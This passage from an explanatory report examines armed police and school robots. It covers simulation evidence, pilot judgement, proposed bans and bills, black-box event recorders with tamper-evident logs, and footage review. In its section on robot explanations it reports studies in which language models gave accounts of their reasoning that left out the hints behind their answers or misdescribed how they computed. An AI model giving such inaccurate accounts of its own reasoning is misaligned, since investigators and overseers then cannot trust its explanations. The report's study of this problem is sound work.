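The best condition nearly halved the number of victims, and the result remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.001). The evidence for robots in general is weaker. With all four robot conditions pooled, victims fell by 25.5 per cent, but the corrected p-value was 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Adding smoke to lights and a siren made the clearest difference, cutting victims by 35.6 per cent. Adding lights and a siren to an aggressive robot made no statistically significant difference. The aggressive approach may also have helped, but the difference between aggressive and passive robots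 when both used smoke could easily be due to chance.

McClurg acknowledges several limits. The participants were not real attackers, although in earlier work, role-players resembled real shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. The simulated people followed a script, the robots had no sensor errors or delays, and the gunman had no chance to learn to ignore or destroy them. The experiment also did not measure whether smoke slowed people trying to escape. The paper describes the group without robots once as part of this study and once as taken from an earlier one. If the group came from the earlier study, differences between the two samples could explain some of the result.

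The robots received the shooter's location from the cameras, so the experiment did not test whether they could identify him, which is the judgement people most want a human to make. This is its most important limit for the question of who should decide. It tested only smoke and obstruction from wheeled robots, so it offers little evidence about pepper gel or a drone that hits someone at speed. It does suggest that getting in an attacker's way quickly could save lives, so any delay for human approval could lead to more deaths.

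### What the pilots can see and who they answer to

In a real attack, the pilots at Deltona would have to identify the attacker. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, tells Straight Arrow that the plan seems to assume a visible, isolated suspect and an otherwise empty hallway, which may not match the first moments of an attack. Michael Dorn, another consultant, points out in Blad's article that several teachers often press their alarms at once, so the attacker may have moved by the time anyone works out the location. A plain-clothes officer with a drawn pistol, or a student who had just wrestled the gun away, could look like the attacker on camera.

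Marston relies on the commander, whose experience should help the team identify the suspect and recognise when that person is about to shoot. This is an advantage over a fixed rule that treats anyone holding a gun as a target. A pilot can turn away when a person in the hallway raises an empty hand, and someone can question that pilot later. But the team has little chance to talk to anyone in 15 seconds, and it sees only what the cameras show. The drones are also meant to arrive before the police, so the pilots may not have the kind of human partner in the building that Sinclair wanted. The drones cannot fly through closed doors, which further limits what the pilots can check for themselves.

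The pilots' authority to use force is less clear than their skill. The Deltona team works for a private company in another state, whereas the three San Francisco officers who could have authorised lethal force worked for a public department under an elected board. The company's legal liability for a mistake is a separate problem, but a school can settle in advance what it permits, and not all have done so. According to Police1, Broward County's school district, also in Florida, said it had not evaluated or authorised any specific drone capabilities, including pepper spray.

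A human pilot may also use force too readily. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warns in Straight Arrow that drones make force easy and low-risk for the person using it, and he expects police to overuse them as they have overused Tasers. Campus Guardian Angel's drones are for armed attacks on schools, where the case for force is strongest. But the company is also developing similar systems for workplaces and houses of worship, where staff might be tempted to call out a drone because a visitor is shouting.

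No one has used the drones in a real school shooting, so there is no record of how often the pilots identify the right person. The drones were not yet operational in at least five of the participating schools in Florida and Georgia when officials spoke to USA Today. In a demonstration in October, two drones circled a dummy before an officer entered the room, which showed that they could distract an attacker whom everyone had already identified. Chris Curran, an education researcher at the University of Florida, hopes to collect data from teachers and students about the drones' impact and how people perceive them, but this would not measure the pilots' judgement. A drill could measure it by putting an attacker, an armed plain-clothes deputy and a student holding a captured gun in the same hallway and recording whom the pilots chose to spray.

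## The case for prohibiting robotic force

People who want to ban robotic force altogether would still object if the pilots were better. In San Francisco, opponents rejected lethal robots even though a senior officer would have authorised every use. Some of their reasons apply to any armed robot: distance makes force easier to use, police departments already face weak oversight, and weapons can misfire or be hacked. The argument that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity applies only when no person makes the decision. Someone who accepted only one of these arguments would want a different rule.

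### Force from a distance

Stanley (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) analyst who warned about school drones, likewise predicts that police will overuse any remote-controlled weapon. He also expects them to use such weapons carelessly and hit people they did not mean to hit. The Policing Project's *Police Robots*, a policy framework from a centre at New York University's law school, describes a related fear that officers will use force more readily against someone they see on a screen than against someone in front of them.

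Arkin draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because people who are not afraid for their lives can wait before using force. Both effects are plausible, and one operator might feel both less panic and less reluctance. The Policing Project notes that American police have not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas police did so in 2016. This is only slight evidence against the prediction of overuse, because public protest has kept some departments from arming robots and left them little chance to overuse them.

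Permission to use robotic force in a few narrow circumstances may also expand. During the San Francisco dispute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that police come to use equipment meant for extreme cases in everyday ways, citing Predator drones flown over protests. Stanley cites Honolulu, where police used a robot dog to scout homeless encampments, although such dogs are usually justified as tools for hostage and barricade situations. These examples involve surveillance, so they show that police find new uses for their machines, but not that this leads to violence.

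This argument is mainly about remote operation. When a robot selects and sprays a person by itself, no operator is looking at a screen. The temptation then affects the manager who decides how many robots to send out and what they may do. That manager is even further from the person being sprayed.

### Departments that rarely answer for force

Stanley reports that over 98 per cent of police shootings since 2013 have led to no criminal charges against the officer. Many of those shootings may have been justified, so the figure doesn't measure how many were unlawful, but it does mean that criminal courts rarely test an officer's account. A department that expects little scrutiny has less reason to be careful about arming a robot.

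Accountability is also weak outside the United States. On 20 November 2026, the French Senate approved a bill that presumes self-defence when an officer fires a gun on duty, unless victims or their families can prove that the force was unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *French Bill Risks Deepening Police Impunity* (2026) objects that families lack access to the evidence they would need to prove this. If a country applied the same presumption to robots, a victim's family would have to prove its case against a police force that owned both the robot and the recordings.

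Asaro (2016) points out in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* that police cameras captured several notorious killings of Black Americans, yet the officers escaped charges or conviction. Relying on after-the-fact review is therefore difficult, because even a complete record of an event does not ensure that a prosecutor will act on it.

Asaro, a scholar of technology and media, also doubts that robots should be held only to the standard of human officers. He considers current police performance a very low bar. Even a robot that followed American rules perfectly could use force that the stricter UN Basic Principles forbid.

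Fair treatment in each encounter would not guarantee fair policing either. Suppose software sends robots wherever police have recorded the most incidents. The robots stop more people there and create more records, so the software sends more robots. Even if a robot treated everyone it met alike, residents of a heavily policed Black neighbourhood would meet it more often than people elsewhere would. Asaro's argument applies whether software or an operator controls the spray.

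Supporters of armed robots could reply that this reasoning would also justify disarming human officers, since a department that cannot be trusted with a robot's pepper spray should not be trusted with pistols. The best answer is that a city cannot easily do without the armed officers it already has, but it can decline a new weapon until oversight improves. This answer supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

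### Misfires, lost signals and hackers

A robot's weapon may misfire, and someone may hack the machine. Stanley adds that the signal between operator and robot may degrade, which matters most when the robot is operated remotely. An operator whose video freezes for a second could spray a person who has just stepped into the robot's path.

An autonomous robot can work without a signal from an operator, but it shares software with every other robot of its model. A faulty update can therefore affect the whole fleet, and a hacker who breaks into the update system can take over many robots at once. An officer's pistol can also misfire, but it can't be taken over remotely.

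A robot can also endanger people while working as intended. In June 2026, EFF asked what would happen if a school shooter fired at one of Campus Guardian Angel's small, moving drones while pupils behind it were running away. EFF could not tell from the company's demonstrations whether the drones can see what is behind them.

Engineers could address some of these objections through testing, encryption and a rule that the robot never fires after losing its signal. The objections therefore justify keeping a particular machine out of service until it passes demanding tests. They justify a lasting ban only if no test could give enough confidence in the machine, which is easier to argue about hacking than about a faulty nozzle.

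### Dignity and perfect accuracy

Human Rights Watch would object to autonomous weapons even if engineers solved all these problems and a robot never shot the wrong person. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, its 2025 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, covers policing as well as war and argues that these weapons violate human dignity because a machine cannot understand the value of a life. The machine turns a person into data, compares the data with a pattern and kills if they match, so it treats even a correctly identified person as an object.

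One objection to the dignity argument is that a man shot by an officer is no better off than a man shot by a robot. Officers sometimes fire by reflex, without considering the value of anyone's life, and some act from contempt. A bystander whom the man was about to kill also has dignity. If autonomous robots wrongly killed fewer people than officers do, a ban based on dignity would allow more wrongful deaths in order to prevent killing by robots. Supporters can accept this, much as many people oppose torture even where it might save lives, but they should acknowledge the extra deaths.

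The argument is probably an objection to veto supervision, because a supervisor who allows force by not pressing a button within four seconds has hardly considered the person it will be used on. It is not an objection to the killing of Micah Johnson in Dallas, because the police chief considered his case and approved the plan to kill him.

The argument from dignity is weaker against pepper spray and nets. A man tangled in a robot's net may feel that police have treated him like a stray dog, but he might feel the same if an officer had fired it. Dignity therefore most clearly supports a ban on autonomous killing. Anyone who wants to ban remote-controlled weapons, or all less-lethal force by robots, has to rely mainly on the other arguments.

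### What the companies promised

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in June that whether American police arm their drones depends more on companies' ethics than on laws. Companies' ethical commitments have had mixed results.

In June 2022, shortly after the Uvalde school shooting, the police supplier Axon announced that it was developing a drone armed with a Taser to stop school shooters. A few weeks earlier, most of the company's ethics board had advised against even a limited police trial. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid public backlash. The pause did not bind anyone else, and four years later Campus Guardian Angel brought pepper-gel drones to Florida schools.

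Also in 2022, the robot makers Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponise their products. Ghost Robotics, which had already built a robot dog with a rifle for the military market, did not sign. Boston Dynamics has since pressed for a law. Wessling (2025) reports in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* that one of the company's lawyers testified for a ban in Massachusetts in July 2025, alongside two industry groups. The company has a commercial reason as well as an ethical one. It says that makeshift weapons on general-purpose robots threaten public trust in the technology. A law would also restrain rivals that never signed the pledge.

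Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of American police drones, said on a podcast in 2026 that the company had wrongly led people to believe it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He now considers it "misguided" for a technology company to forbid such uses. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do. Bry was asked about the military, so applying his answer to police is an inference, but a police department could no longer count on the company to forbid arming its drones.

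### A moratorium with a way out

The Policing Project would suspend all robotic force, lethal and less-lethal. Police could not arm a robot for use against people, use one in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone, or use one to physically threaten anyone. A companion rule would bar robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their movement, except in search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard.

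The framework gives two reasons for prohibiting robotic force. Weak oversight and the legal shields that protect police from liability make it too risky for now, and researchers know too little about how force-equipped robots would affect people and their rights.

The moratorium could last until a task force that included community advocates had studied the subject. The task force might survey the armed robots on sale and in development around the world, and set criteria for judging their safety, accuracy, transparency and data security. It would consult the public, especially in the neighbourhoods where police would be most likely to use the robots. It would also work out which safeguards and use-of-force standards must be in place before the first deployment. Finally, it would study long-term dangers, including any risk to human survival, and propose changes to the law, such as ending immunity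 for injuries caused by recklessness or negligence.

Ending the moratorium when the task force reports would not address all of these reasons for it. A study can reduce ignorance without reforming a police department, so oversight might be as weak as before. Legislators could avoid this by lifting the moratorium only after the recommended reforms had become law.

The Policing Project thinks both supporters and opponents of armed robots should prefer regulation to the present lack of rules. Without rules, supporters risk an early disaster that turns the public against even rescue robots. Opponents worry that regulation would legitimise the weapons, but little now prevents a police department from using them.

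### The Massachusetts bill

The broadest state bill to advance in 2026 was H.5444 in Massachusetts, which the state House passed by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May (Speaker Ron Mariano, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills*, 2026). Its supporters were largely concerned about attacks by civilians. Winchester News (2026) cites a Tennessee man whom authorities caught preparing to attack an energy substation with a bomb-carrying drone, and an Arizona teenager who planned to attack a Pride parade.

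Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, anyone who knowingly made, sold, possessed or operated a robot or drone equipped with a weapon would face at least 18 months in custody. The definition of a weapon includes guns, explosives and chemical irritants such as pepper spray. The bill would also forbid anyone, including officials, to use a robot to threaten a crime or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone. The ban on restraint would rule out Nexwise's net-firing robot dog.

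The bill exempts the US military, the National Guard and defence contractors working within their contracts, and lets the attorney general issue waivers for purposes such as education. Athol Daily News (2026) reported that police could still use armed robots against imminent threats, but the exception in the text is narrower. It lets police use them to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to test and train for such work. On a plain reading, police could use a robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but not to carry explosives to a gunman and kill him, as police did in Dallas.

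Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property whenever an officer would need one to enter. Each quarter, agencies would have to report every use of an armed robot, including the time, target, objective, legal reason and any warrant. The state would publish this information annually. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages or a court order and recover legal fees if they won, though police immunity might limit such suits.

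EFF's June article offers a useful test for a ban, which is whether it covers drones as well as ground robots, and less-lethal force as well as killing. San Francisco's policy bars only deadly force. A New York City proposal leaves out drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. H.5444 does better on both counts, but it may not cover a drone that rams someone, because it bans robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon" and does not clearly address using the robot itself as a weapon. EFF wants a ban to cover such strikes explicitly. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, renewed the group's call for legislation on 30 November.

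H.5444 has not become law. It went to the Senate's budget committee on 21 May, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) showed no further action by the end of August. Regular formal sessions ended on 31 July, but NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) explains that lawmakers can still vote until 5 January 2027 on bills that had reached House–Senate negotiations by 31 July. One of these, an economic development bill, was still unfinished in mid-November. The Senate added a similar robot ban to an economic development bill in 2024, without lasting success, and it is unclear whether the current bill contains the ban.

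### Newsom's veto and the cost of a ban

Both chambers of California's legislature passed AB 2681, a bill against weaponised robots, without a dissenting vote in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September. According to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mintz, Newsom considered the bill too restrictive because it would have limited potentially beneficial police uses of robots and constrained the use of robotic force in some circumstances.

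According to the Policing Project, a robot might stop an active shooter whom officers could not reach safely, or let police use an irritant from a distance where they would otherwise have used a gun. Stanley dismisses the emergency cases as "movie-plot scenarios" that make up a tiny fraction of police uses of force. Their rarity is a good reason not to equip every patrol with armed robots, but it is a weaker reason to forbid them in those rare cases, unless allowing robots in emergencies does lead to their use in ordinary policing.

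A ban on robotic force could still let robots help in an emergency. The most effective robots in McClurg's virtual school used only obstruction, lights, sirens and smoke. The Policing Project's rule against blocking a person's movement might forbid those robots, depending on how broadly police could read its exception for hazards. H.5444 is more likely to allow them, because they do not restrain the gunman and a smoke machine built only to block his view is probably not a weapon.

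## What a robot must record for its use of force to be reconstructed

Video alone can't explain why a robot sprayed a particular person, because it shows only what happened near the camera. If an officer sprays a man who was holding a phone, an investigator can watch the body-camera footage and then ask the officer what she thought she saw. If a robot sprays him, its footage doesn't show whether the software labelled the phone a knife, what confidence it assigned to its label, whether it evaluated backing away as an option, or what was on the supervisor's screen.

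The footage may differ from what the software received. Many vision systems shrink each image before analysing it, so a reviewer watching the full-size video may see a phone where the software had only twenty dark pixels. People also misread video, which no recorder can prevent.

The public seems to expect robots to record more than footage. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, describe a survey about driverless cars in which 73 per cent of respondents expected the law to prohibit driving by software that could not recall a collision. Most wanted the car to store details such as the time, the place, and whether and when it had recognised a human as a human, which is information that exists only inside the machine.

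### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical to do without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that deal directly with people. The paper is not about police robots or weapons. In its design, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with what the robot does.

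One entry in the recorder identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, and another gives the number of stored records. The rest of the memory holds operational records, which can include the commands sent to each motor and what the motor did, sensor readings, sound clips, still images, battery level, Wi-Fi strength, commands from people and the robot's replies. They can also include a code for each decision with a short reason, such as "obstacle detected".

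By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image about every ten seconds. It stores commands such as "Halt" whenever they arrive. Each record includes the date and time, to the millisecond, from the recorder's own clock, plus the time on the robot's clock in case the two disagree.

When a robot's recorder is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. Flight recorders work the same way and typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). A robot that uses force would therefore have to copy its recent records to protected storage as soon as it did so, or newer records might overwrite them.

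The default intervals are too long for a confrontation. If a man raises his phone for a second and a half, a camera that records one image every ten seconds has about a 15 per cent chance of capturing it. More frequent images would take a manageable amount of storage. The sample image in the draft is 307,200 bytes, so ten images a second would fill about 11 gigabytes an hour, or less than 90 for an eight-hour patrol.

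A larger problem is that the draft makes almost everything a reviewer would want optional, including images and decisions, and lets the manufacturer leave the reason for a decision blank. It has no dedicated field for the software's confidence, the options it rejected or the supervisor's screen, though a manufacturer could record these in a field reserved for its own use. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, calls the draft incomplete and invites corrections. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, propose that if a robot has a component that checks its actions against rules, such as Arkin's ethical governor, the black box should also record that component's internal states, so that investigators can see why it made a wrong decision.

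### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the British research project behind the draft, staged accidents to test whether investigators could use such a recorder. In the April 2022 pilot, a volunteer playing an elderly man called Ross lay injured on a kitchen floor near an overturned chair, while a humanoid robot that should have called for help wandered nearby. Other volunteers played the neighbour who found him, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex, but only the man playing Ross knew the whole script.

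Two investigators who knew nothing about the circumstances inspected the robot and the kitchen, interviewed all five people and read the log. Winfield reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although some testimony was unreliable. The team ran the full version in July with an accident investigator and a robot-safety expert, who also got it right. In June 2023, investigators used witness statements and a toy robot dog's log to find out why the toy had begun to misbehave and distress a girl. The team staged only the investigation that time, because acting out psychological harm to a child would have been unethical.

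The fourth exercise, in February 2024, is the most informative because the recorder partly failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift heavy boxes. Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him with the frame's extra strength, and Paul denies it. Later, while Paul is working alone, a box falls on his face. He says the frame stopped him from raising his hands.

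The recorder took twelve readings once a second. At the time of the second accident, every reading dropped to zero, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power. The team had in fact planned the power cut. The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the recorder, and a shove can begin and end between two readings.

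The scuffle was the event in the four exercises that most resembled a disputed use of force, and the record of it contained too little detail to decide between two accounts. The power cut also showed that a row of zeros can mean either that the robot failed or that the recorder did, so the researchers now recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is switched on and working.

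The investigators struggled to interpret the muscle signals and wanted software that could replay the data as an animation. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask sharper questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

These exercises show that investigators can solve a small, staged case when they have a log. They don't measure how much the log helped, because no second team tried the same case without it. The people who ran the exercises had also designed the recorder.

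### A phone taken for a knife

Suppose a patrol robot under veto supervision meets a man in a car park at night. It may spray if its software is at least 80 per cent confident that he is holding a knife, if he is approaching and less than three metres away, and if it has warned him. The supervisor then has four seconds to stop it. The man is holding a phone. An adequate event record might contain these entries:

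| Time | Part of the system | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05.0 | Self-test | Camera and laser working, lens clear, software version 4.2.1 |
| 02:14:07.2 | Vision | Object in right hand: knife 0.83, phone 0.14, other 0.03; image saved |
| 02:14:07.4 | Loudspeaker | "Drop it and step back" |
| 02:14:10.1 | Laser | Man 2.8 m away and approaching |
| 02:14:10.2 | Decision | Spray rule met. Options: back away (path clear), wait, spray. Chosen: spray |
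| 02:14:10.3 | Supervisor's console | Countdown starts; screen shows a still image labelled "KNIFE" |
| 02:14:14.1 | Supervisor's console | Supervisor presses stop |
| 02:14:14.3 | Nozzle | Valve opens |
| 02:14:14.6 | Radio | Robot receives the stop command |

An investigator can use the vision entry to identify a perception error. If the saved image clearly shows a phone and the software still scored it 0.83 for a knife, the software misread good data. If the software had recorded "phone 0.90" and the robot had sprayed anyway, perception would have been sound and the investigator would look for the fault in the rule.

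The rule may also be faulty. The decision entry shows that the robot had a clear path behind it and sprayed instead of backing away. Even if the man had been holding a knife, a reviewer applying the UN's necessity standard could call the spraying wrongful, while one applying *Graham* might accept it. Nobody could tell from the video alone that the software had evaluated retreat as an option.

The supervisor pressed the stop button 0.2 seconds before the valve opened, but the command took half a second to reach the robot and arrived too late to prevent the spraying. Without the entry from her console, she would appear to have reacted only after the spraying had begun. The finding that she acted before the valve opened depends on the console and the robot having synchronised clocks, because an error of a few tenths of a second could reverse it. Timestamp errors are easy to make. In the draft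 standard's sample log, a "Run" command sits between entries at 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but carries the time 08:40:27.1, apparently because of a copying mistake.

The self-test makes a sensor fault less likely. If the lens had been wet, the entry might have recorded it, and the saved image would be blurred. A frozen camera would leave a series of identical images with different timestamps. Investigators should still compare instruments, since a self-test can miss a fault. If the laser put the man at 2.8 metres and the camera put him at six, at least one of them was wrong. This evidence also matters in court. Salvini and colleagues note that UK law presumes a machine was working properly when it produced its data, and that anyone disputing this needs an expert.

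### Replaying the decision

Investigators can test these explanations by rerunning the encounter through the robot's software. They install the same version with the same settings, feed in the recorded images and measurements in their original order and timing, and check that the software again decides to spray. Then they change one thing, which might mean editing the phone out of the man's hand, removing the glare of a headlight or raising the confidence threshold from 80 to 90 per cent. At 90 per cent the robot would not have sprayed, because its confidence score for a knife was 83 per cent.

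Why-because analysis, which Winfield and colleagues recommend for robot accidents, uses the same reasoning. Investigators chart events and things that should have happened but didn't, and link two of them only if the second would not have occurred without the first. In a fictional case like Ross's, a care robot fails to report an old woman's fall. Disinfectant has damaged its sensors, it is too far away to hear her, and it has lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. Repairing the sensors alone would not have helped, because the robot also needed the hub to raise the alarm. Changing one factor at a time can therefore make a real fault look harmless, so investigators sometimes have to change two together.

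A replay may not reproduce the robot's original decision, because some models choose partly at random. Even those that don't may give slightly different results, because processors working in parallel add numbers in a different order each time. A score can change from 0.801 to 0.799, which can be enough to make the robot wait instead of spray. Recording the starting value of the random-number generator helps. If results still vary, a single run can't show what caused the decision, but investigators can repeat the replay many times and compare how often the robot sprays. If it sprayed in 620 of 1,000 runs with the original images and 15 of 1,000 with the glare removed, the glare almost certainly affected the decision.

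Missing data is harder to overcome. A compressed image may lack the detail that misled the software. A model that combines information over time may need several minutes of earlier images, which the recorder may have overwritten. The manufacturer may also have replaced the software since the encounter without keeping the old version, which investigators would need to reproduce the robot's decision.

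Even a perfect replay stops being reliable once the robot behaves differently, because the recorded man can't react to the change. If the altered software makes the robot back away, he still walks forward exactly as he did that night. Investigators can conclude that the robot would not have sprayed at 02:14:14, but not that the encounter would have ended peacefully.

### Stopping the owner from rewriting the record

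A police department or manufacturer with something to hide could edit the log. The draft standard ends every record with a checksum, a short code that the recorder calculates from the contents. The checksum reveals accidental damage but does not protect against fraud, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum.

A cryptographic hash is a much stronger digital fingerprint, since nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same one. The recorder can chain these fingerprints by including the previous fingerprint in each calculation:

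hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint of record n. If someone changes the score for "phone" from 0.14 to 0.04, the fingerprint of that record changes, and so do all the later ones.

An owner who controls the whole log could still recalculate the whole chain. To prevent this, the robot can send its latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as a court or a police inspectorate, every minute and immediately after any use of force. The owner then can't alter anything recorded before the last fingerprint was sent without creating a mismatch. Because a fingerprint can't restore a deleted file, the outside body also needs an encrypted copy of every record that involves force.

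The chain preserves what the robot recorded, whether or not it was true. If a manufacturer programmed the robot to record "knife" whenever it sprayed someone, the fingerprints would still match even when there was no knife.

### How long to keep recordings of everyone else

Recordings detailed enough to explain a robot's use of force also show every resident who walks to a car. To protect those residents, the department could reasonably overwrite ordinary footage after a day or so, and save the minutes before and after the robot sprays, threatens to spray or receives a stop command. It could blur bystanders' faces in working copies and leave the sealed original untouched, because editing it would break the chain of custody.

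Some people complain late, and some failures don't trigger the robot to save its footage. If a robot cornered a woman against a wall without spraying her and she complained three days later, the footage would be gone. Footage of a robot standing by during a beating would be lost in the same way. Keeping everything for a month would help these people, but it would also mean storing a month's footage of everyone's comings and goings. A department could compromise by keeping the images briefly and the text entries for longer. The entries would show that the robot had stood within a metre of someone for four minutes. They would intrude less on privacy than the images, although times and places can still identify people.

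### What the law requires

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out levels for how transparent an autonomous system is to different groups, including accident investigators. The standard is voluntary, so a police robot has to meet it only if a law or purchase contract requires it.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it exempts the military but not ordinary policing. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles make providers and users keep the logs for at least six months. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but Article 12 doesn't mention confidence scores or rejected options. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for law enforcement and other listed uses, according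 to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

It is unclear how many robots that use force the Act would cover. Its high-risk police uses include profiling suspects and assessing evidence, and a separate entry covers remote identification of people by their faces, but no entry covers the use of force. A robot that compares faces with a watch list would probably count as high-risk, but one that only looks for knives might not.

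Under the European Union's amendment, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline may also keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A robot that reached the market in November 2027 could therefore patrol for years without the required logs, although the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

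The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, comes closest to requiring a black box. It requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their safety-related decisions, and owners must be able to keep that data for a year. It also requires a five-year log of safety-software versions. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, gives the regulation's corrected starting date as 20 January 2027. But the regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for the police or the military, so it doesn't cover a purpose-built police robot with a spray nozzle. A security company's patrol robot with a spray nozzle is harder to classify, because the robot may count as machinery and the nozzle as a weapon.

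*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, under the 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's articles on logging, but they won't apply to machines that the regulation excludes.

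Police robots designed to use force could thus fall outside the most specific recording duty in European law. These rules do not apply to American departments operating at home. The surest way for police in either place to get a usable record is to specify its contents in the purchase contract and refuse any robot that can't produce it.

### When the robot gives a reason

The draft standard's field for reasons suits a robot that follows written rules, because the robot can record which rule it applied. A learned model may instead generate a sentence such as "The man raised a knife", which is another output of the model and may have little to do with the calculation that led the robot to spray.

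Salvini and colleagues warn investigators not to rely on a robot's own explanation of its actions, because an explanation produced afterwards may not reflect how the robot actually made the decision. They worry that a judge who knows how often human witnesses lie or forget may too readily trust a machine's fluent explanation. Their argument is conceptual, but experiments on language models support it.

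In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In a separate study that year, Anthropic researchers traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

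Those were language models from early 2025 answering questions, and a patrol robot might use a different kind of software. The result is still a good reason for investigators to test a robot's explanation by replay. If the log lists a raised knife as the reason the robot sprayed a man, they can run the scene again with his hand empty. If the robot still sprays, and holds off only when they change his hooded coat for a suit jacket, then the coat influenced the decision and was missing from the log's explanation.

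## Whether reviewers can find mistakes in the recordings

Even a complete event record helps only if someone reviews it and recognises what went wrong. A hundred robots on eight-hour patrols produce 800 hours of video a night, so a department has to choose what people will watch, and that choice limits which mistakes reviewers can find.

### Four ways to choose what people review

Reviewing only uses of force is the simplest rule, but it misses threats and stops made without good reason, which can be unlawful even if nobody gets hurt. The rule is easy to apply to a robot because its log records each time the spray valve opened. But suppose the robot aims its nozzle at a man, orders him to lie down and keeps him on wet ground for twenty minutes. No reviewer sees the recording, because the valve never opens. The same happens if the robot blocks the only exit from a car park until a woman explains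 why she is there.

A random sample costs less, and nobody can influence which records it includes. Over time it can also show how common a fault is. But it misses most of the people a robot has wronged. If the department samples all its patrol footage instead of only uses of force, it can also find threats and bad stops, but it rarely will. Suppose the robots wrongly corner ten people in a month and a reviewer watches a random 1 per cent of the footage. The reviewer has just under a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those incidents (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

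Complaints are better at revealing threats and stops, because the person who was threatened or stopped knows what happened. They miss people who were drunk, who fear the police or who assume that nobody will believe them against a machine. Where residents have lost faith in the police, they may therefore make few complaints however badly the robots behave in their neighbourhood.

Software can scan every recording, but it detects only what its developers designed it to detect. It may also repeat the robot's mistake. If the robot mistook an object in a man's hand for a knife, screening software that uses the same vision model will probably do the same and fail to flag the recording.

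A department can combine these methods. It can also widen the first one by reviewing certain other events as if the robot had used force. Examples are aiming a nozzle, ordering someone to stay put, and spending a minute within a metre of someone who is trying to leave. A robot can log all of these events automatically.

### What happens to body-camera footage

Police body cameras offer the best evidence of how much recorded footage people watch. Most of it goes unwatched unless someone complains or there is an obvious problem, according to Axios' *Chicago company Truleo uses AI to scan police bodycam footage* (2023). Truleo, which sells software for screening the footage, told Axios that departments typically examine less than 0.01 per cent, while its chief executive told Fox News that it was less than 1 per cent. These figures could differ a hundredfold, and the company has an interest in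 both being low. Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* also says that departments can review only a fraction of their footage. The National Policing Institute's *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* calls the usual practice "random sampling and unstructured supervisory review".

Supporters of body cameras hoped that officers would behave better if they knew someone might watch. Anderson et al. (2025) report that the evidence shows no consistent improvement in officers' use of force, stops or arrests. The prospect of review will not make a robot more careful, so its footage helps only if a person finds the fault and has it fixed, or if the robot's managers become more cautious because they expect a review.

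Screening software is supposed to solve the shortage of reviewers. ProPublica reports that one such program, Truleo, costs about $50,000 a year and flags behaviour that supervisors select, such as interrupting civilians, swearing, using force or muting a camera. Several of these signs depend on what an officer says, so they would be little help in reviewing a robot that repeats one recorded warning.

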